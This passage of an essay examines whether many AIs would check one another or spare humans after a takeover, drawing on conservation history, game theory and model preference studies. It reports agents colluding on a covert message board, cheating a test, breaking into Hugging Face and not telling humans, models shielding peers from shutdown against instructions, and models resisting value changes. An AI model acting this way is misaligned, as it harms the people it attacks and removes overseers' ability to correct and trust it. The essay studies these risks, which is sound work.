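A small preference for keeping people alive could still fail to affect the deal. An AI that spends resources on people while its competitors don't will grow more slowly, and may have little bargaining power by the time they negotiate. A patient AI could avoid this by behaving like the others at first and acting on its preference later. That would work for most aims, but this one requires people to survive until the AI acts.

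Another AI might also want something incompatible with human survival. Christiano mentions an AI that wants to turn the Earth in particular into a giant data centre. If the merged agent valued this at two ten-thousandths of the whole, it would outweigh the wish to leave people where they are.

The nine indifferent AIs would lose only a billionth by sparing humans, but they would know that the tenth was willing to give up far more for this, and could demand most of that in return. Opponents in a legislature can likewise demand concessions that use up everything an advocate stands to gain. Humans would still be spared as long as the AIs reached an agreement.

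The merged agent would hold all the power, so the outcome would be unipolar, but its restraint would have come from a bargain among several interests. A defender of the reply to Musk could count that bargain as support, though a single AI with an equally small preference for humans would have shown the same restraint without one.

### Would AIs check one another?

Some optimists expect AIs to restrain each other much as people do. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to break down arguments about AI risk by guests on the Lex Fridman podcast. One guest, Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, argued that a person's own AI assistant would be at least as smart as any AI trying to manipulate that person, and would block such attempts like a spam filter. He also expected breakthroughs to spread through the industry so quickly that nobody would keep a decisive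 lead.

LeCun's argument depends on AI assistants being on the side of the people they assist, as well as being diverse. In the terms of the reply to Musk, he assumes that humans already have advocates among the AIs. If they do, his second point helps them, since an advocate that is only slightly behind is more likely to defend them in time.

A different argument doesn't require any AI to value people. *What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do* draws on evolutionary biology and game theory to argue that agents with power over one another often settle into something other than conquest or extermination. Others make a legal argument that an AI surrounded by equally powerful AIs would want secure property rights, because it might be the next to lose its property. Robbing humans would weaken the rules that protect all the AIs. Societies don't confiscate the savings of everyone over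 80, even though few people that old could resist, and AIs might also expect to become obsolete one day.

On this view, humans could live on investments and pensions long after their work was worthless. But the people who don't rob pensioners usually have elderly parents and expect to grow old themselves. AIs would need some other reason to give humans legal protection, and they could limit that protection to AIs instead.

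Yudkowsky argues that if twenty superintelligences with different aims shared the world with humanity, the natural outcome would be for them to cooperate with each other and leave humans out. They could make promises that depended on each other's code, which humans could not check reliably.

Rival human powers have cooperated at the expense of weaker groups. At the Berlin Conference of 1884–85, European governments that had fought each other for centuries agreed on rules for claiming African territory, with no African ruler present. Formal rights didn't always protect the weaker side either. The Shoshone and Bannock, for example, lost the hunting rights in their treaty.

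Colonised people could ally with one invader against another, and some AI researchers hope that humans could likewise ally with one AI against others. An AI that disliked its share of the gains from a takeover could warn people about the other AIs. Humans could promise it a reward and back the promise with courts and contracts, whereas AIs plotting a takeover would be relying on partners who had just shown that they break their word. The reward needn't be large if the AI had modest wants. In the same discussion, sceptics replied that humans probably wouldn't get around to making such offers, and that people might not be able to tell which AI was telling the truth once all of them were much smarter than any human.

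Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein likewise point out that small states often gain influence by joining coalitions. A small state usually has something to offer, such as a harbour or a vote in an assembly. Humans would have the most to offer early on, while AIs still needed human factories and consent.

### How likely is restraint?

In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), published by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, Ryan Greenblatt roughly estimates what would happen to humans if misaligned AIs seized effectively all power. He guesses that about 50% of living people would die in expectation, and that there would be a 25% chance of human extinction. He counts it as death if an AI changes someone into a very different person without informed consent.

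He calls his notes low-effort and the topic very speculative, and says he ran out of time to discuss why AIs might care about people. He also thinks moderate disagreements about the figures shouldn't change what anyone does, since losing control to AIs would be terrible even if everyone survived.

Greenblatt's estimate depends largely on weak preferences. He thinks there is perhaps an 85% chance that the AIs would have at least a small motivation to keep humans alive. They might care a little about humans themselves, or expect a reward from someone who did, such as aliens they met later. He sees about a 20% chance that a small motivation wouldn't be enough, for instance because the AIs were impatient or were racing each other. Multiplying 0.85 by 0.8 gives about a 70% chance that a small motivation exists and is enough. After adjusting for stronger motivations, he puts the chance that industrial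 expansion alone would kill a large share of humanity at around 25%, and that it would kill everyone at 15%.

He adds that the AIs might also kill people to win or keep power. He guesses that this would kill about a quarter of humanity on average, with a 5% chance of extinction. He gives an 8% chance that the AIs would actively want to kill people or do something equally bad to them, with extinction in about half of those cases. A small preference for human survival would do little to prevent either, because an AI fighting for control would have far more than a billionth of its resources at stake.

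One reader of the notes followed the reasoning but couldn't put the chance that AIs would care even a little above 10 to 15%. Most of that came from possible dealings with aliens, and only about 1% from preferences the AIs picked up in training. The reader thought that if developers had made an AI care about people properly, it probably wouldn't have taken over. Replacing Greenblatt's 85% with 12%, and keeping his next step, cuts the chance that a small motivation exists and is enough from about 70% to about 10%, so people who disagree on this one estimate can reach very different conclusions.

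Greenblatt also considers AIs that don't want to expand quickly, perhaps because they dislike change. He writes that if several AIs hold power and even some of them want fast expansion, it will happen unless the AIs coordinate or the others fight to stop it. So the reluctant ones can't protect humans just by holding back. As with the ten actors who shared a forest, the result depends on the rule that combines their decisions.

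Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein are more hopeful about having many AIs. In their thought experiment, each new AI has a 10% chance of being aligned with human values. If one AI defeats all the others, humanity has a 10% chance of a friendly ruler. If a large population of AIs survives, about a tenth of them will be on humanity's side. They think a large population is safer because humans would almost certainly have some advocates. But they acknowledge that humans could become civilian casualties in a long war between AIs, and that if such wars were likely enough, it might be better to take the 10% chance on a single AI.

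Even if some AIs advocate for humans, they may not be able to protect them. The table below applies the earlier forest calculation to ten AIs that decide independently. The first column of figures uses the 10% from the thought experiment as the chance that each AI wants to spare humans. The second uses Greenblatt's 85%, although he meant it for the AIs as a group.

| How the AIs settle the matter | Chance that humans survive if each AI has a 10% chance of wanting to spare them | The same, if each has an 85% chance |
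|---|---|---|
| One AI has all the power | 10% | 85% |
| Each AI can wreck the Earth by itself | almost 0 | 20% |
| Six of the ten can bind the rest | 0.01% | 99% |
| Any one AI can protect the Earth from the others, or buy them off | 65% | almost 100% |

Someone who thinks AIs will probably be kind has the most to lose from dividing power among AIs that can each destroy the Earth, since the chance of survival falls from 85% with one AI to 20% with ten. Someone who thinks AIs will probably be indifferent gains a good deal from dividing power, but only if a single advocate can protect humans against the other nine AIs. That might be possible if defence is much easier than attack, or if the advocate can pay for what it wants. Majority rule, which worked badly for bluefin tuna but well for whales, would be almost useless to someone who expects indifference.

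Greenblatt's remark about expansion suggests that AIs would start out under open access. They would have to build the arrangements in the last two rows, as governments had to build the whaling commission, and perhaps much faster. CITES was signed ten years after the first call for a treaty, and an AI that can double its industry in a month may have expanded across the whole Earth in less time than that.

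Like the forest figures, these assume independence. If the ten AIs all end up wanting the same things, every row becomes the first row.

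## Whether AI systems differ in their interests and whether any value humans

In the table, each of the ten AIs has an independent chance of wanting to spare humans. Applying it to real systems would require knowing how many AIs hold power, how much their aims differ, and whether any of those aims include human welfare. These can vary separately, since a single AI could care about people and a hundred rival AIs could all be indifferent to them.

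No AI holds power on that scale yet, so how many eventually will can only be forecast. But researchers have started to measure how similar current models' preferences are and how these models weigh people against AIs. In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents attacked a company together without permission, which also gives some evidence of how copies of a model treat each other and outsiders.

### How to count copies

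A company can run many copies of a model it has trained at once, each with its own instructions and its own record of what it has done. Copies that want the same outcome still have only one interest, much as the European Union casts 27 votes for one policy at CITES meetings.

Copies of the same AI model can still be rivals if each copy's goal refers to itself. Suppose each copy wants to keep itself running, but only one can run. Their interests conflict even though their characters are identical. If each copy instead wants the world to contain as many paperclips as possible, their interests don't conflict, because no copy cares which one makes the paperclips.

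People can also give copies of the same model opposing work, such as writing a logging company's application and writing the objection to it. If instructions determine what an AI pursues, a model with a thousand clients has roughly as many interests as those clients do. But the model might also have aims of its own that it follows when nobody is giving it instructions. In that case, the copies would stop differing once AIs no longer answered to people, which is when humans would need them to differ.

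Political scientists have a simpler version of this problem when they count parties, since a simple count gives a tiny party the same weight as a huge one. Markku Laakso and Rein Taagepera (1979) proposed dividing 1 by the sum of the parties' squared seat shares. Ten equal parties then count as ten, but two parties with 95% and 5% of the seats count as 1/(0.95² + 0.05²), or about 1.1.

Those are the shares of the two models behind the attack of July 2026. The most detailed independent account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR is a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and two of its researchers wrote the report with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents, which are models that can carry out long series of actions on a computer. It had given them ExploitGym, a test of whether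 an AI can use a particular flaw to break into a piece of software. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but some discovered they could leave messages for each other in a system they all used to install software.

About 1,200 agents used this improvised message board, and about 700 of them later attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Many had tasks that could not be solved in the permitted way. Most of the attackers were trying to learn how the test was scored so that they could cheat. About 95% of the attackers were copies of one unreleased OpenAI research model, and about 5% were copies of another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Laakso and Taagepera's formula puts the effective number of models among the 700 attackers at 1.1.

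The agents acted much as if they shared a single interest. They shared discoveries that didn't help with their own tasks, and METR noticed none that tried to free-ride on the others' work. Some ran experiments for the group that were likely to ruin their own attempt at the test. One wrote in its reasoning, "We should obey collective." These volunteers often gave up little, because they thought they had already disqualified themselves, and other agents pressured them to go through with it. One researcher said OpenAI had also trained the agents to collaborate in certain cases, which may explain the teamwork.

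The agents also quarrelled. One responded furiously when another apparently overwrote its work, and some began signing their messages cryptographically after an accidental impersonation. The agents shared an aim, but they still needed rules because the copies had different information, which led to disputes, mostly about how to do the work.

Copies of an AI affect who wins a contest even when they add no new interest to it. Governments opposed to whaling had to persuade other countries to join the whaling commission before they could win the 1982 vote. If AIs settled disputes with one vote for each running copy, an AI with enough computers could create a majority by copying itself.

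### How alike models from different companies are

Models from different companies differ, but they mostly learn from the same text and get rewards for the same kind of helpful behaviour. Some developers also train new models on the output of existing ones.

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested whether models also have similar preferences. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as the model receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They showed pairs of these to 23 models, 18 of them open-source, and made each model choose the one it preferred. They showed each pair in both orders, since a model may favour whichever option comes first.

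They then looked for a set of values that would explain each model's answers. In their statistical model, an outcome *x* has an average value μₓ and a variance σₓ², which allows for inconsistent answers. The probability of choosing *x* over *y* is

P = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If *x* is worth 1 more than *y* on average and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose *x* about 84% of the time. The better this formula predicts a model's answers, the more it makes sense to say that the model has consistent preferences.

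The formula fitted larger models better. The largest models also had circular preferences in fewer than 1% of the sampled sets of three outcomes, meaning they preferred the first to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first. Mazeika and colleagues also found that models with higher scores on a general-knowledge exam had more similar values, even when different companies had made them. They hypothesize that overlapping training text is the cause.

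Some of the growing similarity may come from larger models answering more consistently, because weaker models answer more erratically and erratic answers can't closely match anything. An overall score can also hide an important disagreement, since two models could rank 499 outcomes identically and differ only on whether humans should survive.

In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Liwei Jiang and colleagues argued that different models give strikingly similar answers to open-ended requests. In their best-known example, they asked models for a metaphor about time, and the answers reportedly fell into two clusters.

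Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) re-examined this result in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* When they sorted the answers by what each compared time to, they did not find two clusters. They also objected to the original study's baseline, which compared answers to the same request with answers to unrelated requests. Any two metaphors about time will seem similar when the alternative is a recipe. Some extra similarity remained after they allowed for this, but they could reliably make the answers more varied just by changing the prompt. They leave open whether the hivemind is real.

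Even a large effect of this kind would reveal little about interests, because lobbyists for opposite sides often write in the same style. The preference tests are more relevant. They give some reason to doubt that ten models from ten companies would have independent aims, and the forest calculation showed that ten actors who think alike are no safer than one.

Developers could probably make their models less alike. Mazeika and colleagues retrained a model to match the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly, a group chosen to resemble the American population, and the model's preferences also shifted on questions that weren't in the training. But more variety would not help people if current models all valued them already.

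### Choices between AIs and people

The same study estimated how models weigh people against each other and against AIs. For each group, Mazeika and colleagues assumed that the value of *N* lives, or *N* years of good health, is *a* ln *N* + *b*, and estimated *a* and *b* from the model's choices. They then calculated how much of one thing the model treated as equal to a given amount of another. By this method, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, valued about ten American lives the same as one Japanese life. It ranked its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, and the wellbeing of other AIs above that of some people.

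The method can make a mild preference look extreme. Suppose *a* is the same for two groups, and *b* is higher by 1.15 for one of them. If *a* is 1, one life in the favoured group is worth e^1.15, or about 3, in the other. If *a* is 0.5, it is worth e^2.3, or about 10. A low *a* means that the model responds only weakly to the number of lives at stake, so a model that was merely bad at taking numbers into account could seem to value some lives far less than others. GPT-4o may also deny having such preferences when asked directly, and it isn't obvious whether that denial or the method's result better predicts what it would do.

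More encouragingly, larger models in the study mostly disliked outcomes that would give an AI coercive power, although a few capable ones did not. Larger models were also less willing to have their values changed. This resistance would make an AI that valued humans a more dependable advocate for them, but it would also make a misaligned AI harder to correct.

Walter Laurito and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, asked language models to choose between two products, scientific papers or films, one described by a person and the other by an AI. The models chose the item with the AI's description more often than human judges did. The study had only 13 human judges, so it could not estimate human taste precisely. The models may also have preferred the AI's style of writing without favouring AIs themselves. The bias could still hurt people who compete with AIs to be chosen by a model, for example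 when a company uses a model to sift job applications.

Peer-preservation is a more direct sign of siding with AIs. In the experiments in *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, all eight models tested sometimes protected another AI from being shut down, against their instructions. The researchers are unsure why. Rogelberg (2026) reports in *The AI kill switch just got harder to find* that they suggest the models may be imitating the way people in their training text protect each other, or may have a general aversion to harming other agents, "or perhaps something resembling AI solidarity".

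An AI with a general aversion to harming others might protect people too, whereas an AI with solidarity only towards other AIs would be a poor advocate for them. Researchers could test which explanation is right by putting a person in the place of the threatened AI, with as much at stake, and seeing whether the models went as far to protect the person.

A model would not necessarily give anything up to get what it says it prefers. When Mazeika and colleagues let models answer freely, for instance about which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models chose the option they had ranked highest just over 60% of the time, and they didn't have to give up anything to choose a painting.

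The tests may also make models look kinder than they are, because developers train current models to serve people and reward answers that sound considerate. A model that had only learned to sound caring might act differently once it no longer needed human approval. These tests don't cover that situation, because the people running them can switch the model off.

### Agents that held back from the attack

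Roughly 500 of the 1,200 agents on the message board took no part in attacking Hugging Face, but few of them seem to have refused. METR counted 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began. Over 90% of these quickly joined in, so at most about 50 of them stayed out. The other non-participants had left by then or arrived later, and many agents stopped running early on 12 July for reasons METR could not determine.

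An agent could also stay out of the attack because of its assignment. METR found that a small fraction kept to their own tasks, and an agent close to solving its puzzle had little reason to break into another company. It might have joined if it had been stuck. Researchers could test this by giving it the same impossible task as one of the attackers, but METR couldn't do this with the research model because OpenAI had deactivated it.

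The two models may have differed in their willingness to join the attack. In its main search for agents that had used the board, METR found 1,074 copies of the research model and 122 copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. If 5% of the 700 attackers were copies of Sol, about 35 of the 122 took part, or 29%, compared with about 62% of the research model's copies. This is a rough calculation from rounded numbers, and the copies of Sol may have run at different times or had less time to work. If the gap is real, one model can be noticeably less willing to join an attack than another from the same company.

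At least one agent refused because it concluded that another agent was doing something malicious and that it should keep away, a reason unrelated to its task. A second noticed that it could delete or restart machines at Hugging Face and held off because of the ethical risk, but it kept using stolen credentials. These agents were exceptions. Many agents wrote that the attack was outside what they were allowed to do, then carried on. One reasoned: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

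None of the agents told a human. METR's search found between three and six that considered it. Some of these thought reporting wasn't part of their task, and others saw no way to do it but didn't look for one. One agent that came across a private key called for urgent containment, but addressed this to the other agents.

An agent called 38148C came closest to advocating for people. Another agent, which had gained access to an email account, asked the board for consent to write to a researcher and request permission to use the researcher's private dataset. 38148C vetoed the idea because the message would be unwanted contact or an attempt to manipulate a real person, and the other agent dropped it. But 38148C seems to have objected only to manipulating an individual and not to breaking into a company, since an agent of the same name had found the stolen credentials and devised the first successful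 way into Hugging Face's servers.

There may have been other objections that METR missed. It had six days on OpenAI's premises to study transcripts that were often millions of words long, so it relied on copies of GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of them. That model had taken part in the attack, and METR noticed that it tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reviewing. OpenAI also set the scope of the investigation and could remove material that wasn't public, though METR says any removal important to its conclusions is noted in the text.

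The agent that refused to take part did not prevent the attack, because the others had open access, like whalers on the high seas. The veto on the email worked because the agent that wanted to send it asked first and accepted the answer. The board had conventions for pausing or blocking risky plans, but agents didn't always follow them. One announced a risky plan, allowed about 40 seconds for objections and went ahead when none came. Another complained that many agents were ignoring a request to wait, but it couldn't make them stop.

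## What such protection gives the protected

If some AIs value humans and can impose rules on the rest, and if the analogy with conservation holds, humans would get roughly what protected wildlife gets now. For most wild animals, this means that people try to preserve the species but may still authorise the killing of individual animals. Under section 7 of the Endangered Species Act, for example, a project that doesn't jeopardise a species may still get permission to harm some of its members.

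### The elephants of Kruger

Kruger National Park in South Africa protects its elephants from poachers, but its own staff killed more than 14,000 of them between 1967 and 1994. Managers wanted to keep the population at around 7,000 because they feared more elephants would strip the trees and ruin the habitat of other species. They usually killed whole family groups, but spared some calves and moved them to other reserves. In one of these, Pilanesberg, young males that had grown up without older bulls killed more than 40 rhinos in the 1990s.

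The policy succeeded by the managers' standard, since Kruger never came close to losing its elephants. Animal welfare groups objected to the killing itself, and the park stopped culling in the mid-1990s. Twenty years later it had more than twice as many elephants. In 2008 the government allowed culling again as a last resort, though Kruger has not resumed it on the old scale.

An AI that cared about humans as Kruger's managers cared about elephants might not need many humans. Conservation biologists often use Ian Franklin's (1980) rule of thumb that a population needs about 500 breeding members to keep its genetic variety in the long run, though others have argued for higher numbers. Even a population of 50,000, which would be in no danger from inbreeding, would be only about one in 160,000 of the people now alive.

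According to the reply to Musk, some AIs must value humans, which could mean valuing the species or valuing each person. The history of conservation is mostly about species. People who love a particular horse or dog seldom write wildlife laws, but they are a better model for what most humans would want from an AI.

### Pandas and earwigs

In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that even a humanlike wish to preserve nature would not do humans much good in an AI, because people mostly want to preserve the parts of nature they find beautiful or interesting. People campaign for pandas, while the giant earwig and the gastric-brooding frog went extinct with little public notice. Some people would gladly get rid of the mosquitoes that carry malaria. Conservation also often loses to other goals, but Yudkowsky and Soares set this aside because better technology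 might remove the need to choose.

The frog is an awkward example because people had little chance to save it, however they felt about it. Biologists described the Australian species, which raised its young in its stomach, only in 1973. It vanished from the wild within about a decade, possibly because of a fungal disease that nobody had yet identified. The general claim is still sound, and the government's spending on endangered species, which favours large animals, supports it.

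Yudkowsky and Soares also think that people who could preserve nature perfectly wouldn't want to. Screwworm flies and botflies lay their eggs on or in living animals, and the larvae eat the flesh. With good enough technology, people might alter these insects to give their victims an anaesthetic or lay their eggs in plants. An AI might similarly find some human states of mind abhorrent and breed humans without loneliness or music.

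*If Anyone Builds It* extends this to an AI with almost all human values. If it lacked only the desire for novelty, it might give people the same excellent day over and over. An AI that wanted people to get what they want might grant every wish, including someone's wish for humanity to end. Or it might govern people forever by the values of the 2020s, when its training began. Yudkowsky and Soares offer these as illustrations, not forecasts, because they don't expect an AI to care about humans even this much.

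The argument shows convincingly that there are many ways to care about someone badly, but it is weaker as an estimate of how likely they are. Conservationists could already try to breed tigers that don't attack people, but few want to, because they value tigers as they are. An AI could value humans in the same way, though nobody knows how to make sure that it does. People don't extend this attitude to every species. The United States eradicated the screwworm within its borders by releasing billions of sterilised flies, and hardly anyone objected.

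### Whether more advocates would help

Competing advocates can correct this selectivity if they care about different things. Most people who give to wildlife charities may prefer pandas, but the Xerces Society works for butterflies and other invertebrates. Kruger's managers were concerned with the elephant population as a whole, while welfare groups cared about each animal, so elephants were safer from culling once those groups had some influence.

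Advocates can also agree on a rule that protects more than they themselves care about. In the 1970s the Endangered Species Act protected the snail darter as well as the bald eagle, so the few people who cared about the fish could use a law that most members of Congress had passed with animals like the eagle in mind.

Adding advocates doesn't correct a prejudice they all share. Advocates can also want incompatible things. In 2024 the US Fish and Wildlife Service adopted a plan to shoot up to about 450,000 barred owls over 30 years because they crowd out the northern spotted owl. Animal welfare groups sued to stop it. Both sides were defending owls, and either outcome will harm some of them.

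What happens to humans also depends on the rules by which the AIs make decisions. Suppose five AIs all want to keep humans, but each wants to change one thing about them. If every change needs the consent of all five, and each AI dislikes the other four changes, humans stay as they are. If the AIs can trade votes, and each cares more about its own change than about stopping the others, all five changes go through. Humans would then be changed more than if any one of the AIs had been in charge.

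### What humans have that elephants lack

During the argument about culling, nobody could ask the elephants whether they would rather have fewer calves or move to Mozambique. Humans can talk, so an AI that cared about their wishes would not have to guess them. This would help with several of Yudkowsky and Soares's examples, since people who were tired of the values of the 2020s could say so. But being able to speak helps only if the AI gives some weight to what people say. The US government removed the Shoshone from Yellowstone even though they could speak too.

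Humans also start with nearly everything an AI would need, whereas pandas never owned anything people had to buy from them. Humans own the computers and power stations, write the laws and run the courts.

People also choose what an AI learns from and which behaviour its training rewards, an influence chimpanzees never had over the design of human beings. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that, in principle, developers would not have to list every human value. Developers might instead be able to build an AI that wanted to help people do whatever they were trying to do, including what they would try to do if they were wiser. Yudkowsky and Soares think humanity could one day manage this, but call it a pipe dream with today's methods, especially for companies in a race.

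These large differences make the comparison with wildlife too gloomy a description of the present. They are less reassuring about a time when AIs own the power stations and build their own successors, so humans would need to use their advantages before then.

### Allies and rights of one's own

Even people who depend on allies benefit from being able to speak and act for themselves. Enslaved people in the British Caribbean had no vote and no representatives in Parliament. Campaigners in Britain, some of them formerly enslaved, petitioned on their behalf for decades. Enslaved people also fought for themselves, and at the end of 1831 tens of thousands in Jamaica joined a revolt led by Samuel Sharpe, a Baptist deacon. The authorities crushed the revolt and hanged Sharpe, but it helped persuade politicians in London that slavery had become too dangerous to keep. Parliament voted to abolish slavery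 in 1833.

Slave owners had friends in Parliament, and the terms favoured them. The government paid the owners £20 million in compensation and gave the people they had enslaved nothing. It also required most of the enslaved people to go on working for their former owners, largely unpaid, for up to six years. Protests in the Caribbean and a new campaign in Britain ended this arrangement in 1838, two years early. The allies had won a law that the enslaved people could not have passed by themselves, but it was a compromise to which the enslaved people had not agreed.

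Rights of one's own are better than such protection, because their holders can sue or vote when their allies lose interest. But somebody still has to enforce those rights. In 1896, about 130,000 Black men were on Louisiana's voting rolls. The state then introduced literacy and property tests, with an exemption that mostly helped white voters, and by 1904 only about 1,300 remained. The US Constitution still forbade states to deny Black men the vote because of their race, but the federal government had largely stopped enforcing it. Black Americans won effective protection in 1965 through their own marches and lawsuits, with help from allies in Congress.

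Humans whom AIs spared out of kindness would be even less secure than the freed people of Jamaica were in 1834, unless humans could also put pressure on the AIs. This raises the question of whether humans could keep some standing that didn't depend on any AI caring about them.

### Making peace pay

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), law professor Peter Salib and philosopher Simon Goldstein propose that people could protect themselves by giving rights to AIs. They want the law to let capable AIs make contracts, own property and sue those who harm them. Companies already have these rights, although nobody thinks a company shares all of humanity's goals.

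Their argument starts from current law, under which an AI is its developer's property. A company that finds its AI pursuing the wrong goals is allowed to delete or retrain it, and will usually want to, because a better AI could use the same computers. The AI can't pursue its goals if it no longer exists, so it has a reason to resist. Since the government would side with the company, the AI may have a reason to disable the government too.

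Salib and Goldstein model this as a game between AIs and humans. Each side can either leave the other alone or attack, which means trying to disable the other permanently. The table lists the AIs' payoff first and the humans' second.

| | Humans attack | Humans leave AIs alone |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | 1,000 and 1,000 | 5,000 and 0 |
| AIs leave humans alone | 0 and 5,000 | 3,000 and 3,000 |

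Whatever the humans do, the AIs are better off attacking. They get 5,000 instead of 3,000 if the humans are peaceful, and 1,000 instead of nothing if the humans attack. The humans are in the same position, so both sides attack and get 1,000, though each would have had 3,000 if both had stayed peaceful. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player's best choice leaves both worse off.

Threatening the AIs with punishment wouldn't help, because they already expect deletion. A peace treaty between the two sides wouldn't be enough either, because if one side broke it and won, no court would be left to hear the case.

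#### Why animal-style protection isn't enough

Humans could instead give AIs the kind of protection that anti-cruelty laws give animals, such as a right not to be deleted without good reason, and still make the AIs work for them almost all the time. In the model, if the AIs obey under these conditions, they get 1,500 and the humans get 3,500. The AIs prefer this to fighting, which would get them 1,000, and the humans prefer it to leaving the AIs alone, which would get the humans 3,000.

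This peace would end if humans became kinder and left the AIs alone, because the AIs would then do best to attack and take 5,000. It would also end if attacking a peaceful opponent were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, because no transfer could then satisfy both sides. Humans would have to give up more than 1,000 of the 3,999 to make obedience worthwhile for the AIs, which would leave humans with less than 3,000, too little for them to want the arrangement.

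AIs would also have trouble trusting such rights. The rights burden humans and bring them little they can count on, so AIs would expect humans to withdraw the rights when the burden became heavy. Salib and Goldstein point to factory farming as evidence of how little people will give up for others who can suffer. Likewise, if humans lived under protections that burdened AIs and gave the AIs nothing in return, humans would have good reason to worry about how long the protections would last.

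#### Trade

Trade is different because both sides gain from it. Humans might give an AI some computing time to use as it liked, and the AI might give them a vaccine. Without enforceable contracts, each side would be tempted to take what it was offered and hand over nothing. In the model, an honest exchange is worth 3 to each side, a successful cheat gets 5 while the victim gets 0, and each gets 1 if neither delivers. A court that makes cheats pay damages leaves each side with 2 when a contract is broken, so both do best by keeping their word.

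A single exchange earns each side 3, far less than the 5,000 from a successful attack. But the two sides can trade repeatedly, while an attack ends the game. After 1,667 exchanges, each side has earned 5,001, more than it would have gained by attacking. The payoffs for war and lasting trade are then as follows:

| | Humans attack | Humans trade |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | 1,000 and 1,000 | 5,000 and 0 |
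| AIs trade | 0 and 5,000 | More than 5,000 each |

Each side now does best by matching the other, whether the other keeps the peace or attacks, so peace depends on mutual trust. Suppose lasting trade is worth 6,000 to an AI, and it believes that humans will trade with probability *p*. It expects 6,000*p* from trading and 5,000*p* + 1,000(1 − *p*) from attacking, so it should trade only if *p* is above one half. If trade is worth 10,000, the threshold falls to one sixth. Salib and Goldstein want governments to grant the rights early, before AIs are dangerous, partly because this would show that humans meant to trade.

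Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting, which means counting later gains for less, and say that including it would generally just mean more trades were needed. But with enough discounting, no number of trades is enough. If each exchange is worth 0.1% less than the one before, even an endless series adds up to only 3/0.001, or 3,000, which is less than the gain from attacking. With these payoffs, peace is better only if the loss per exchange is below 0.06%. Salib and Goldstein say their numbers are only schematic, and larger gains from trade would raise this limit. But an AI that was impatient, or that expected humans to become useless soon, might still prefer to attack.

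The model also treats humanity as a single player, as Musk's "we" did. In reality, one company might delete an AI while everyone else traded with it. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge this simplification, but expect the law to make most people follow the same policy.

Some evidence suggests that trade encourages peace. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have long traded with each other have had less religious violence. In an experiment, Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. But none of these groups could do without the other as easily as a very advanced AI might do without humans.

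### When humans have nothing to sell

Salib and Goldstein concede that their proposal fails if humans have nothing to offer. They think that point could be a long way off, even if AIs become better than humans at everything. Their example is a tax lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. She would lose $500 of work by doing it, so she pays an accountant $300, even though the accountant takes twice as long. Economists call this comparative advantage. An AI that wanted to find prime numbers might likewise pay humans to look after its servers, so that it could spend all its computing power on primes.

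This works only if humans don't use up whatever the AI is short of. An AI that is short of chips loses little by keeping people alive. But if it is short of energy, even feeding people uses some of what it needs, and Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that it would do better to let humans "starve in the dark".

In an online discussion also titled *AI Rights for Human Safety*, a commenter, Seth Herd, objected that the lawyer's time is scarce because she can't copy herself to do the tax return, whereas AI developers could make a new worker for each task. Humans would then have to charge less than it cost to run an AI worker, which might eventually be too little to buy food. Herd expects humans to survive in the long run only through benevolence.

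Salib replied that copies still need chips and power, so the outcome depends on which of these runs short. He compared humans to South Korea, which grew rich by trading with the much richer United States. Even if AIs owned nearly everything, what was left might make humans very wealthy by today's standards. That is possible, but AIs might compete with humans for the sunlight on their fields, which Americans didn't do to South Koreans. Herd suggested giving property rights only to the first AIs, or capping what they could own.

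Humans also need some power to inflict losses on an attacker. Suppose a war would destroy 20% of everything and each side had an even chance of winning. Each could expect 40% from fighting, so both would prefer any peaceful division that gave each of them more than 40%. Now suppose the AIs were 99% sure to win and a war would destroy only 1%. They could expect about 98% from fighting and the humans about 1%, so a deal could leave humans with at most about 2%. If the AIs were certain to win and a war would destroy nothing, they would gain nothing from a deal.

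Rights might even help the AIs reach that point, because they could spend their earnings on weapons or on making themselves smarter. Salib and Goldstein would forbid such spending and fine AIs that attempted it, which becomes possible once AIs have property to lose. They would not grant AIs a right to copy or improve themselves. They also suggest a system that would cripple the production of advanced chips if AIs attacked, since this would hurt the AIs more than people. These measures work only if humans notice in time and can carry out their threats.

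*AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) argues that giving AIs rights would not rule out the simplest threat, switching them off, because courts already balance one person's rights against another's and could allow officials to shut down a dangerous AI after due process. A powerful AI might still prevent a shutdown that the law allows.

*Against Coercion* (2026) proposes giving AIs still more, including inalienable ownership of the computers they need and of their own weights, the numbers that make up a model. It argues that a superhuman AI with these rights would stay loyal partly because the agreement would also protect AIs from each other. This argument depends on AIs having different interests, but not on any of them valuing humans. It gives AIs a reason to want a legal system, though they could write one that left humans out.
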